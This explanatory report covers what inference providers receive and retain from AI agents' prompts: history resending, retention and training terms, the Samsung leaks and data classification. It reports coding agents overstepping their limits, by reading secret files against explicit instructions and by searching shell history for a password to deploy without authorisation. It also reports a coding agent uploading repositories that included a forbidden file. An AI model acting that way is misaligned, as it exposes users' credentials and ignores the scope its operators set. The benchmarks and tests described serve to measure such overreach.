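# What a hosted language model's provider learns from an agent's prompts, and how to control it

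## What an agent sends with each model call and who can read it

A hosted language model runs on machines its user doesn't own, and the user's software reaches it over a network. The company that receives the text and runs the model on it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, is the inference provider, or provider for short. Many programs use such a model only to answer questions that people type. An agent also reads files, runs commands and looks up records, then continues from what it finds, often for dozens of model calls in a row with nobody at the keyboard. The provider must receive everything the model works from, so deciding what an agent may handle also determines what the provider, and any company working for it, may receive.

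The model only produces text, and an ordinary program around it, the scaffold (some writers call it a harness), does the rest. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a loop in which the scaffold sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions it specifies, sends back the results, and repeats until the work is done. The scaffold opens files and runs commands on the customer's own machine, but the model that picks the next command runs at the provider and can use a file's contents only if they are in the request.

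### What one request contains

The prompt is the whole content of one request, and the user's own words are usually a small part of it. It begins with a system prompt and tool descriptions, which the scaffold supplies. The system prompt states the model's role, what it may do and which rules apply. It often describes the session too, including whether commands run in a sandbox and whether there is network access. The tool descriptions give the name, purpose and parameters of each action the model may request. Joshi notes that scaffolds can also write changing facts into these descriptions, such as the list of connected models or the remaining quota. Even a request sent before the agent has opened any files therefore reveals something about the customer's setup.

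The conversation comes next. It includes the user's messages, the model's replies and, for models that require it to be sent back, the model's earlier reasoning. Retrieved files, images such as screenshots, and tool results are interspersed among these. A tool result is whatever a tool returned, such as the text of a file or everything a command printed.

Tool results can contain secrets because nobody writes them with an outside reader in mind. *SlotGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to keep private local data out of agent transcripts, describes a case from an audit of session logs. A debugging command printed a list of running processes, including a command line with an Azure OpenAI key as the fallback value of an environment variable. The key, which the user had not typed, thus became part of the transcript bound for the provider. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*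 (2026) describes a similar path for skills, the bundles of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular job. A script prints a credential to standard output, and the output enters the model's context.

To limit long results, some scaffolds cut the text off, while others save the full output to a file and send a preview with the file's path. Whether the provider receives a secret in a long log may then depend on where in the log it appears.

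### Why the history goes out again on every call

Most model interfaces keep no memory between calls. The model computes its reply only from the text in the request, so the scaffold has to resend anything from call 5 that the agent needs at call 20. The scaffold keeps a transcript on the customer's side, appends each new reply and result, and builds the next request from the whole transcript.

A company's coding agent might make 40 model calls to finish one task. It reads public documentation before call 1, private source code before call 2 and a customer record before call 3, perhaps to reproduce a bug the customer reported. Before call 4 it reads a .env file, which holds a developer's settings for local work and, in this case, a cloud access key. With full resending, an item the agent reads before call *k* of *n* appears in *n* − *k* + 1 requests.

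| What the agent reads | Before call | Appears in requests | Number of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documentation | 1 | 1 to 40 | 40 |
| Private source code | 2 | 2 to 40 | 39 |
| Customer record | 3 | 3 to 40 | 38 |
| .env file with the access key | 4 | 4 to 40 | 37 |

The user never typed the key and may not know that the agent opened the file. A turn can also run well past 40 calls. Joshi's own scaffold stops a turn only at about 100 steps, where each step is one request plus the tool runs that follow it. In a turn that long, the agent would send the same key 97 times.

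The count of 37 can be too high or too low. When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in, the scaffold usually replaces the older part with a summary, which may or may not include the key. Of two scaffolds that Joshi examined, one does this at half the limit and the other at 85%. If the same hosted model writes the summary, that adds one more request containing the old text. Retries after failures also raise the count. Joshi's request layer tries three times inside each of six rounds, so a single call can produce many transmissions. Some scaffolds also switch to a backup model when the first is overloaded or out of quota, and the backup may belong to another vendor. In that case, the call and result pairs go to the second provider, which then has the key even though the user never decided to send it there.

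When the provider stores the conversation, the scaffold sends only an identifier and the new items, and the provider assembles the rest of the prompt from its own copy. OpenAI's documentation lists a conversations endpoint whose contents stay until the customer deletes them, and its Responses interface also stores data unless the customer sets *store* to false. In the example, the key now crosses the network once, but the model still processes it 37 times, and the provider has to keep a copy.

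Prompt caching lowers the price, but the scaffold still sends the full text. If the beginning of that text matches text the provider has processed recently, the provider reuses the intermediate results, which are key/value tensors (arrays of numbers that the model computes from the text). OpenAI says it may store these tensors for up to 24 hours, in encrypted form, on the machine that computed them.

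Caching also gives operators a reason to leave a secret in the history, because the cache covers a prompt only up to the first point where it differs from an earlier one. If a scaffold removes the key at call 20, the provider has to reprocess everything after the cut, and the operator pays for that work again.

### Where the encryption ends

Agents reach providers over HTTPS, which encrypts requests with TLS to protect them from anyone listening on the network. The receiving machine decrypts each request because the model computes on the text itself. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for ordinary use with large models. In normal service, the provider must therefore hold the access key in plaintext, at least briefly in memory, each time it processes one of the 37 prompts.

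Another company may decrypt the call before it reaches the provider's own machine. For its US and EU regional addresses, OpenAI uses a service from the network company Cloudflare so that decryption happens inside the chosen region. Cloud hosts and routing services may also handle the call. All of these companies are technically able to read the text, though what they do with it varies. A confidentiality label on the key, listing who may read it, would have to name all of them for the call to be allowed.

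### Five things a recipient may do with the text

A company that receives a prompt may process it, store it, let its staff review it, train a model on it, or pass it to others. A customer can infer little about the other four from a promise about one. An August 2026 Business Standard article on providers' data policies warns that a provider may keep data for a time to secure its service without adding it to a training set, and that one that promises not to train on data may still store it after responding.

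Processing is the one use of a prompt that a customer cannot refuse, because it is the service the customer is buying. It includes running the model and usually some automatic screening for misuse.

Storage means that the provider keeps a copy after returning the response. OpenAI divides stored data into abuse-monitoring logs, which it keeps to detect misuse, and application state, which features such as saved conversations require.

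A provider can store prompts without staff review, meaning that no person reads the text. According to Business Standard, Anthropic retains prompts sent to its Mythos-class models for safety work, but its personnel cannot read them by default. A controlled process allows review when automated systems flag something.

Training uses the text to adjust a model's weights. OpenAI says that since March 2023 it has not trained on data sent through its API unless the customer opted in.

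An agent's data can go to the companies that host or secure the service and to third parties that the agent brings in. When an agent uses a remote tool server through OpenAI's interface, the data it sends there falls under that server's retention policy, not OpenAI's.

The risks of storage, review and training depend on the item. Anyone who reads a stored copy of the access key can use it until the company revokes it, so storage and review are the serious risks for the key, and training is a lesser one. For the private source code, a company might well consider training the more serious risk.

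xAI's coding agent Grok Build supplied a case in which several of these acts came apart in plain view. The Hacker News' *Grok Build Uploaded Entire Git Repositories to xAI Storage* (2026) reports tests by a researcher who publishes as cereblab and who captured the traffic of version 0.2.93. When the agent read a .env file that was under version control, the contents went into the model request unredacted, including a planted API key and database password (both fake). The same contents also landed in an archive bound for storage. Over a separate channel the program uploaded the whole code repository, with its full history, to a Google Cloud bucket that xAI ran. Among the files was one that the researcher had told the agent not to open. In a test on a 12 GB repository the requests to the model came to about 192 KB, and the storage channel moved 5.10 GiB.

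Turning off the "Improve the model" setting did not stop the uploads, because it governed only training. The captures prove that the code was transmitted and stored, but they cannot show whether xAI trained on it or whether its staff looked at it, and cereblab claimed neither. The uploads stopped on July 13 after a change on xAI's servers. In the same researcher's comparison, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex sent no repository bundle, so uploading whole repositories is not general practice among coding agents. But a scaffold is a program with network access and can send data outside the prompts, so a customer who inspected only the prompts could have missed nearly everything that Grok Build sent.

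### How often coding agents read secret files unasked

In *LLM Coding Agents Are Munching Your Secrets*, Roleke (2025) tested something very close to the fourth read in the running example, the .env file. He placed realistic secrets in six open-source projects, ran Claude Code and Codex on them in containers, and logged every outbound message through a proxy between the agent and the provider. When the prompt asked the agent to look around the codebase and help with setup, every agent sent at least one secret from each project on each run.

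That prompt gives an agent a reason to open configuration files. When Roleke instead had the agents invent their own task and carry it out, they sent much less. Claude and GPT-5-nano sent no secrets from one project, but every agent sent at least one from each of the other projects. A prompt to add a small feature gave similar results. In the last variant, he told the agents never to open .env or .yml files, but they still sent some secrets.

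The strength of this design is that the proxy records what left the machine, rather than what the agent reported about itself. However, six projects is a small sample, and the makers have since replaced the models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Roleke's company also sells a gateway that filters secrets out of prompts. He asserts that providers train on the credentials of customers without an enterprise plan, but a proxy cannot observe whether they do.

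Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave four coding agents 500 harmless tasks, with confirmation prompts switched off, and counted the runs in which an agent went beyond what the user had authorised. In one replicate, Claude Code overstepped in 26.7% of runs on the 30 scenarios that concern credentials, Codex CLI in 16.7%, OpenHands in 10.0% and Gemini CLI in 9.3%. The user in one recorded run asked the agent to deploy a service to a staging server, and the agent searched the shell history for a database password, copied it into a settings file and ran the deployment. The output of that search is a tool result, so if the agent resends the full conversation with each request, every later request contains the password.

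These percentages do not rank the products. Claude Code's totals in that replicate are identical to those from its run with GLM-4.6, a model Anthropic did not make, so its 26.7% appears to mean 8 of 30 scenarios with that model. The benchmark probably underestimates disclosure, because it does not count reading a .env file as overstepping when the task seemed to call for it, though doing so sends the provider just as much. It may overestimate disclosure under close supervision, since a person who sees a confirmation prompt can refuse.

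Qu and colleagues also measured how much a written limit reduces overreach. On 76 paired scenarios covering every kind of overreach, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 3.9% of runs when the prompt spelled out the permitted scope and in 15.8% when it did not. With GLM-4.6, the gap was 17.1 percentage points on the paired scenarios but 2.6 on the full benchmark, which also varied other features of the tasks. Written limits thus seem to reduce overreach by an amount that depends heavily on the task, and they do not reliably eliminate it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) treats a written rule against reading secrets as a preference, not as enforcement.

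Reports from ordinary use agree with this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) catalogues user complaints, including one that Codex read a .env file without permission while exploring a project to fix a test. eve.gd's *claude code can consume transmit and compromise your env files* (2026) describes a colleague's use of Claude through the code editor Cursor, where the agent read .env even though an instruction file forbade it. These reports can't show how often this happens, because nobody counts the sessions in which the agent didn't read the file.

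## Deciding what may be sent: the Samsung leaks and company bans

Since written instructions do not reliably keep an agent out of secret files, a company has to decide before the agent starts work what the provider may receive. Many companies first faced that decision in early 2023, when employees were copying text into ChatGPT by hand. Samsung Electronics is the best-known case.

### Three disclosures in 20 days

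Samsung's chip business, the Device Solutions division, had blocked ChatGPT for fear of leaks. On March 11, 2023, it lifted the block and told staff not to enter private information. By March 30, Samsung had identified three incidents, according to *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT* (Jeong, 2023), an Economist Korea article that many later accounts rely on.

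One employee got an error while running a program that downloads equipment measurements from a database, pasted the faulty source code into ChatGPT and asked for a fix. Another pasted in the code of a program that identifies yield problems and defective equipment, and asked ChatGPT to optimise it. The third recorded a meeting on a smartphone, converted the recording to text with an app from Naver, a Korean internet company, and gave the text to ChatGPT to write up as minutes, so Naver may have received the contents of the meeting too.

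A Samsung official declined to confirm any of this to Jeong. According to a Bloomberg report in The Japan Times (2023), Samsung later acknowledged in an internal memo that engineers had uploaded source code, although the memo dated the leak to April. The details of the other incidents still come mainly from Jeong's article, and they have changed as others retold them. In the Tom's Hardware version, for example, the employee with the meeting record wanted a presentation.

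Samsung first responded by limiting each question to 1,024 bytes, which is about a thousand characters of code or roughly 340 characters of Korean in the usual encoding. The limit stops people from pasting a long program all at once, but they can still paste it in pieces, and a cloud access key fits easily.

The ban came a month later. *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* (Kim, 2023) quotes an April 28 memo to the Device eXperience division, which makes phones and appliances. The memo "temporarily" restricted generative AI while Samsung prepared security measures. From May 1, staff could not use such tools on company devices, and on their own devices they were not to enter anything about the company. *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (Jo, 2023) reports that staff could be fired for violations. According to The Japan Times, Samsung was concerned that outside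 companies would store the data on their own servers, where Samsung would find it hard to retrieve or delete, and that other users might see it.

The memo went to a different division from the chip division, where the leaks had occurred. Accounts differ on how the chip division responded. Kim's sources said it sharply reduced use of the tools without banning them completely, while Jo writes that it told its staff to stop using them for work.

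### Did other ChatGPT users receive the secrets?

TechRadar's *Samsung workers made a major error by using ChatGPT* said that the meeting notes and source code were "now in the wild". PCMag, as quoted in APH Networks' *Samsung Software Engineers Busted for Pasting Proprietary Code Into ChatGPT*, said only that the secrets could appear in future answers to other people. Several things would have had to happen after an engineer pasted the material before a stranger could see it, and the evidence covers only the beginning of that process.

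OpenAI received the text, since ChatGPT could not have answered without it, and probably stored it, because ChatGPT saved conversations by default. OpenAI's consumer terms at the time also allowed it to train on conversations, but none of these reports gives evidence that it trained on Samsung's. Even if it did, a later model would have exposed the code only if it reproduced the code accurately enough to be useful in a reply to someone outside Samsung. The reports cite no such reply, and Jo called it unclear whether the information had reached other users.

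Text can also reach strangers without a model being trained on it. On March 20, 2023, within Samsung's 20 days, a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Nothing connects that fault to Samsung's text. OpenAI afterwards added checks that cached data belonged to the user requesting it. According to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*, a coding agent published a credential in 2026, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of customers' prompts and then tested the secrets in them.

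The claim that Samsung's secrets became available to other users is therefore unproven, and outsiders have no good way to check it because OpenAI does not publish its training data. But Samsung lost control of the text when it reached OpenAI's servers, so the memo's concern about retrieving and deleting it was sound whether or not anyone else ever saw the code.

### From a pasted key to a public dataset

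One credential has been traced from a prompt to training data. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* describes a search by Truffle Security, which makes a tool for finding leaked credentials. The company scanned the public datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, and checked with each issuing service whether the credentials it found still worked. It counted 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets. That is probably an undercount, since only about 670,000 of roughly 815,000 dataset repositories finished scanning cleanly.

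One leaked key, for Amazon Web Services (AWS), was linked to a Brazilian lending company. Someone had pasted code containing the key into a chatbot, much as the Samsung engineers had pasted theirs. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations, included the exchange, and other people copied it about 18 times. The key still worked when Truffle Security tested it. Another key, for the blockchain service Infura, went from a single ChatGPT conversation into a similar collection, WildChat, and from there into 1,131 datasets.

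Both collections came from chatbots that researchers had offered to the public under terms that let them publish the conversations. The person who pasted the AWS key was therefore sending it to the researchers as well as the model's provider, and the researchers published it. These cases do not show that OpenAI or any other provider trained on a customer's private prompts, and Ayrey does not show that a model ever repeated the key in an answer.

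The owner of a leaked key can revoke it, which makes every copy useless at once, but Samsung had no equivalent remedy for its source code or the contents of its meeting.

### From blanket bans to narrower limits

Other companies made similar decisions in 2023. Apple restricted some employees' use of ChatGPT and GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, according to *Apple clamps down on employees using ChatGPT* (Gordon, 2023), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Amazon had warned its staff in January against uploading confidential information. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup and the Korean manufacturers SK Hynix and POSCO also banned or restricted such tools.

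Samsung's experience shows how a blanket ban can backfire. The company built its own model, Gauss, but The Dong-Ilbo's *Samsung launches groupwide AI transformation* (2026) reports that it never became popular with employees. Some reportedly moved work material to their personal phones, used outside AI services on it, and carried the results back to company systems. If so, the ban led employees to send some of the data to providers Samsung had no contract with, through accounts it could not inspect.

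Samsung reversed course in June 2026, when its phone and appliance division began allowing ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude on June 12 (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*). The chip division was using Claude that month and preparing to add the other two, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea Inc. races to put AI agent on every desk* (2026). A Samsung official told The Dong-A Ilbo that the group would buy the services under business agreements with separate security protections.

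Three American companies were meanwhile adding restrictions, according to press accounts from September 2026. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, pressed Anthropic for an irrevocable promise of zero data retention before offering Anthropic's latest model in Palantir products. Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive work and used its own Nemotron models for proprietary projects. Global Security Mag reported that the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton barred employees from using Anthropic's commercial model for cybersecurity work involving proprietary software.

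These accounts come from unnamed sources in The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model*. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report appears in NDTV's *Palantir, Nvidia To Curb AI Use Over Data Safety Fears*. If the accounts are accurate, customers' concerns have changed since 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they don't train on customer data unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic's customers were upset by a June change that let it keep usage logs for 30 days. The restrictions are also narrower than Samsung's ban. Palantir set a condition on the contract, while Nvidia and Booz Allen limited what work staff could use the model for.

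### Sorting the data before choosing a provider

These cases suggest that a company should sort its data into classes and name a person responsible for each class before deciding which providers may receive it. It can classify most of its data by asking whether it could undo a disclosure and whether anyone outside the company has a claim on the data. The table applies these questions to the items from the earlier coding agent example and to Samsung's yield code. The permissions are illustrative, and a company with different contracts might set them differently.

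| Class | Example | Can the company undo a disclosure? | Permitted recipients | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Public documentation | No need | Any provider | Documentation lead |
| Internal | Ordinary private source code | No | Providers whose contracts rule out training and limit storage | Head of engineering |
| Entrusted | Customer record | No, and the customer may have a claim | Companies that the customer's contract and the law allow | Privacy officer |
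| Critical | Code that analyses chip yield | No | Only machines that the company controls | Head of manufacturing |
| Credentials | Cloud access key | Yes, by revoking it, but not what someone did with it first | No provider | Team that runs the account |

Credentials are easy to decide about. A model can write code that uses a key without seeing the key's value, so withholding the value usually doesn't hinder the work. The critical class is harder, because withholding that data means the company can't use the strongest hosted models for that work. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security told Global Security Mag that the anger over 30-day logs was misplaced, but he still runs open-weight models (models anyone can download) on his firm's own machines for particularly sensitive work.

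Sorting data comes before choosing a provider because providers change their terms. When Anthropic introduced its 30-day logs, a company with a table like this one could have looked up which classes it sent to Anthropic and asked the owners of that data whether the new terms were acceptable. Without one, it would have had to review everything at once, accept the change, or ban the product. A company that chooses the provider first also has a reason to define its classes so that it can keep using the product it has already bought.

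The owner matters because the person who wants an answer is badly placed to judge the risk. Samsung's March 2023 notice left that judgement to engineers who had broken code to fix. An owner should know what harm a disclosure would do, have the authority to refuse, and hear about every change in a provider's terms. The Korea Herald's *Samsung bets on AI to reinvent how it works* reports that each Samsung affiliate will now have a team responsible for data governance. These teams are also responsible for AI transformation strategy, so they will sometimes have to refuse data to projects they are supposed to promote.

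Sorting takes work, and most companies have many files that nobody has classified. They can begin with tasks that involve only clearly harmless data and keep those files out of reach. Choi Byung-ho of Korea University told Song (2026), in *We Need ChatGPT and Gemini*, that the Korean chipmakers would probably take a similar approach, either starting in areas unrelated to security or reducing the risk with measures such as access control.

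A more basic objection is that harmless items can be revealing in combination, which a table that classifies each item separately misses. Donald McFarlane of Xcape, also quoted in Global Security Mag, warns that thousands of mundane interactions can together expose very sensitive information. An owner can reduce this risk by giving some combinations, such as a full set of internal meeting records, a stricter class than their parts, but no one can list every revealing combination in advance.

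### Why a rule about pasting fails for an agent

According to OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026), every Samsung Electronics employee in Korea is to have access to the Codex agent. Suppose an engineer there gets the same error that led to the first disclosure in 2023. The engineer pastes no code or data and types only "find out why the measurement download fails and fix it". The agent opens the source code, then a settings file with the database password, then runs the program and reads the measurements it prints. All of this can go to the provider.

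A rule against entering confidential information works only if a person selects the text, recognises that it is confidential and can stop before sending it. In this example, the sentence the engineer typed complies with the rule, but the engineer may never see the settings file, and the agent may be unable to tell that the measurements are more sensitive than other numbers. Samsung's other measures would also work poorly for agents. The threat of dismissal would not deter a program, and an agent's system prompt and tool descriptions could use up the 1,024-byte prompt limit before the task begins.

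For an agent, the class has to apply to the place where the data is kept, such as a folder, a database or an account. The owner then decides before the run which of these the agent can open. A command can still print data from somewhere the agent never opened, as when a list of running processes included an Azure key.

The decision also has to cover the whole session, because the scaffold usually resends the yield code even when a request is about something harmless. The owner has to approve any backup provider too.

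## Reading the standard terms on training, storage and human review

In the classification above, ordinary private source code may go only to providers whose contracts rule out training and limit storage. To apply a rule like that, the data's owner has to read the provider's terms, which differ by product. For each product, the owner needs to know whether the provider trains on prompts, how long it stores them, who may read them, and which exceptions apply.

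Providers rarely put all their terms on training, storage and human review in one document. OpenAI's Services Agreement, in effect since January 1, 2026, covers what OpenAI may do with API data. OpenAI (2025) supplements it with a data processing addendum, and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) prevail over the agreement where the two conflict. OpenAI's developer documentation, which is undated, gives the storage period for each feature. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) state only that Google logs paying customers' prompts for "a limited period of time". Google's *Abuse monitoring*, a separate policy page, gives the period as 55 days.

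### The defaults for business customers

The table gives the defaults for an ordinary model call through each company's API. The Anthropic column comes mainly from *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company's retention policy for its commercial products.

| | OpenAI API | Anthropic API | Gemini API, paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the provider train on prompts? | Only if the customer opts in | Only if the customer opts in | Only if the customer opts in, except for models that enforce Google's policies |
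| How long does it store them? | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | 55 days |
| Who may read them? | Authorised employees and specialised contractors | The retention policy does not specify | Authorised employees, after a flag |
| When may it keep them longer? | When the law requires it, or to protect its services or others from harm | When the law requires it, or to enforce its usage policy | When the customer saves them in a dataset |
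| Date of the terms | Agreement effective January 1, 2026; documentation undated | Undated | Terms effective March 23, 2026; monitoring policy updated April 28, 2026 |

OpenAI's promise not to train on API data dates from March 1, 2023, and its wording leaves unclear whether it covers text that customers sent earlier. The entry on who may read stored data comes from a summary of OpenAI's privacy page, as of July 2026, by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms. The entry lists contractors, so an owner who wants to name everyone with possible access would have to include them as well as OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI also scans images and files for child sexual abuse material, and keeps suspect images for manual review regardless of the customer's retention setting.

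Anthropic keeps some data much longer than its default of 30 days. If its classifiers flag a chat as violating the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the prompts and responses for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. It keeps data associated with feedback, including bug reports, for five years. If a developer reports a problem during an agent session, Anthropic could therefore keep its copy of the session for five years instead of 30 days.

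Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow it to retain prompts sent to some of its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, and to perform safety reviews on them, even if the customer has a zero-retention agreement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic began relaxing this retention requirement for enterprise customers in September 2026.

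Google's employees may assess a prompt or response that an automated system has flagged, and Google may also select a whole project for manual review if its activity is consistently suspicious. An agent that tests a company's own systems for security holes could well look suspicious.

### Does Anthropic keep API data for 7 days or 30?

Anthropic's commercial policy gives an API retention period of 30 days, and so does another copy of the policy on its support site. However, some secondary accounts claim that Anthropic cut the period from 30 days to 7 on September 14, 2025.

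Anthropic's June 2026 change also fits the 30-day figure. It introduced 30-day storage for designated models, and Anthropic told organisations without a zero-retention arrangement that nothing changed for them, which would be odd if their data had previously been deleted after 7 days. The policy is undated, so a 7-day period may have applied for a while, but a customer deciding now should plan on 30 days.

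### The same agent on a consumer account or a free tier

Anthropic's commercial policy does not cover Claude Code when the user logs in with a Free, Pro or Max account. Two developers at one company can therefore run the same version of Claude Code on the same repository under different terms, and no one could tell from the repository which terms applied.

The difference grew in 2025. Anthropic had trained on consumer conversations only if users opted in, but its new policy allows training unless they opt out. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) records the change for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks such policies. Anthropic showed existing users a pop-up and gave them until October 8, 2025 to decide, after which they had to choose before they could keep using Claude (Anthropic, 2025). It also extended storage to five years for users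 who allow training.

The change applies to new or resumed chats and coding sessions, so reopening an old session may bring its earlier contents under the new terms. If the session contains the cloud access key from the running example, Anthropic may keep the key for five years, rather than the API's default of 30 days.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) similarly cover individual users and leave the API and ChatGPT Enterprise to the business terms. The consumer terms for most countries outside Europe, as ConductAtlas quotes them, allow OpenAI to use content to "develop, and improve" its services. Those terms apply when an employee pastes code into a personal ChatGPT account, even if the employer has a business agreement.

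Google's terms differ for free and paid use. When a customer uses the free quota, Google may use the prompts and responses to improve its products and train models, and human reviewers may read and annotate them. Google first disconnects the text from the customer's account, API key and cloud project. That hides who sent the text, but it wouldn't remove a password or a customer's name from it. Google tells users not to submit confidential information to the free service.

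A call to the Gemini API counts as paid only if it goes through a cloud project with an active billing account. If a developer tries out an agent with a key from an unbilled project, the unpaid terms cover everything sent, even if the company pays Google for other projects. Google applies its paid data terms to customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom even on the free tier.

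A billed project can also end up under the unpaid terms. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes a Contributor Tier, which gives developers up to 50% off certain models, including Gemini 4 Argon, if they allow Google to use their data for product improvement and training. The setting applies to a whole project, so turning it on lets Google use data from every agent in that project that uses those models.

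### Why store=false leaves the abuse-monitoring log on

OpenAI may keep the same exchange both as application state (here, the saved response) and in the abuse-monitoring log. The *store* parameter controls only the application state.

The customer sets that parameter in each request. If it also switched off the log, anyone who planned to misuse the model could avoid monitoring by adding a few characters to the request, as a user of OpenAI's developer forum pointed out in *PSA*, a discussion of API logs. To keep prompts out of the log, a customer has to apply to OpenAI for approval. One arrangement, Modified Abuse Monitoring, keeps prompts out of the log but leaves the saved responses in place.

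| Setting for OpenAI's Responses interface | Prompts in the abuse-monitoring log | Saved response |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Up to 30 days | At least 30 days |
| *store* set to false | Up to 30 days | None, apart from temporary copies |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | None, with rare exceptions for images and files | At least 30 days |
| Both | None, with the same exceptions | None, apart from temporary copies |

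The temporary copies include the cached tensors that speed up repeated prompts and the responses to background requests. OpenAI keeps those responses for about 10 minutes so that the customer can retrieve them.

OpenAI's documentation is easy to misread on this point. Its summary table lists the application state for the Responses interface as "None", with a pointer to exceptions, but the notes further down give 30 days as the default. A reader who stopped at the table would conclude that there was no response storage to turn off.

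Google's newer interface for agents, the Interactions API, works in a similar way. Google stores each interaction by default for 55 days on the paid tier and one day on the free tier. The free tier has weaker protection against training despite its shorter storage period, so one can't be inferred from the other. A customer can set *store* to false, but Google's abuse-monitoring policy contains no exception for such requests.

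Turning off storage also prevents the scaffold from running the task in the background or continuing a conversation by sending an identifier, so it has to resend the full history with each call. Some operators will prefer to leave storage on and delete each interaction afterwards. Google allows that only if the customer still has the interaction's identifier, so the scaffold has to save every identifier.

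### Features that keep data by design

Some features can't work unless the provider stores data. For example, a customer can upload a file once and refer to it in later requests, or submit a batch of requests for the provider to process when it has capacity. The retention periods below come from OpenAI's documentation and Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
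| Uploaded files | Until the customer deletes them or an expiry date that the customer set passes | Until the customer deletes them |
| Batches | Until the customer deletes them | 29 days |
| Stored conversations or hosted agent sessions | Until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes them |
| Code that runs on the provider's machines | Until its container expires or the customer deletes it | Up to 30 days |

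Anthropic keeps batches for 29 days, which is no longer than its usual retention, so this limit matters mostly to customers who have arranged for shorter storage. The entries that last until deletion deserve more attention. OpenAI's stored conversations last until deletion, and so do their abuse-monitoring logs, which are therefore not limited to the usual 30 days. Deletion also doesn't always take effect at once. With the older Assistants interface, OpenAI removes an object from its servers 30 days after the customer deletes it, and keeps it indefinitely if the customer never does.

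Google also keeps developer logs for the customer's own use, separate from its abuse-monitoring logs. They contain full requests and responses. They are on by default for the Interactions API, and for the older Generate Content interface in projects created on or after October 26, 2026. The customer can turn them off or shorten the usual retention period from 55 days to as few as 7. But logs that a developer saves to a dataset, perhaps to test a new version of the agent, have no expiry date, according to Google's *Logs and datasets*.

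Business chat products also keep conversations so that users can return to them. In Claude Enterprise, Anthropic retains data indefinitely unless the customer sets a retention period. An owner who approved Anthropic's API because of its 30-day retention period would need to decide about Claude Enterprise separately.

The developer of a scaffold often chooses these features, and the owner of the data may never hear about it. Google recommends the Interactions API for all new projects (*Interactions API*), so a team that follows this advice and accepts the defaults will have every interaction stored for 55 days. The owner should find out which endpoints the agent calls as well as which provider it uses.

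### How much text a 30-day log holds

Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 model calls a day and the provider keeps each request for 30 days. After the first month, the provider holds about 300,000 requests at any time. With 55-day retention, it would eventually hold 550,000. If the company uses OpenAI's Responses interface with its default settings, OpenAI may also have a saved copy of each exchange, which would bring the 30-day total to about 600,000 copies in two stores.

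Scaffolds usually resend the history with each call, so a single secret can appear in many of those requests. At 40 calls per task, 10,000 calls a day is 250 tasks. Suppose one task in 50 reads a .env file before its fourth call, as in the running example. Then five tasks a day each send a key 37 times, and a 30-day log contains 5 × 37 × 30 = 5,550 requests with a key in them.

If the company stops using the provider, the log empties gradually, and half of the 300,000 requests remain after 15 days. Revoking the keys immediately makes those 5,550 requests much less dangerous, but source code and customer records in the rest stay readable until the provider deletes them.

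Even rare exceptions add up when the provider keeps the requests for a long time. If Anthropic flagged one call in 1,000, a made-up rate, and kept each flagged request for the full two years, it would eventually hold about 7,300 flagged requests (10 a day × 730 days). These would be a small fraction of the traffic, but they are the requests that someone is most likely to read.

### What a promise not to train leaves open

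A promise not to train usually covers only the provider's general models. Google doesn't use paid customers' abuse-monitoring logs to train models, except those that enforce its policies. OpenAI's Services Agreement lets OpenAI use customer content to prevent abuse but, by default, not to develop or improve its services. Training a misuse classifier on a customer's prompts could fall under either provision, so a careful customer would ask whether OpenAI may do this before signing. The prompts would still become training data, but the risk is smaller than with a general model because a classifier returns a score instead of writing text for other users.

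Google's grounding feature bases a model's answers on Google Search results. When an agent searches the web through it, Google stores the prompt, its context and the output for 30 days, and may use them to debug and test the systems behind the feature. Anthropic may anonymise an organisation's data for research or statistics if the organisation's contract permits, and may then keep that data longer.

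The promise also doesn't cover information about the prompts. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs can include the results of its classifiers, and Google collects token counts, safety-filter triggers and IP addresses under separate data-protection terms. These records wouldn't reveal the yield code, but they could show when a company's agents were busy and what kinds of content set off a filter.

Someone in the customer's organization can also waive the provider's promise not to train on customer data. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* describes an opt-in for training in the API dashboard. Anthropic's Development Partner Mode permits it to train on what the customer submits, and Google has the Contributor Tier and shared datasets. An owner who approved a provider because it doesn't train on customer data should also control who can change these settings, or at least hear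 when somebody does.

### What a customer can check

A customer can verify most of what happens on its own side. It can see which account an agent uses, whether the Google project has billing enabled, and which data-sharing settings are on. It can inspect outgoing requests to confirm that the scaffold sets *store* to false. It can also try to retrieve a response, which should fail if the provider saved nothing.

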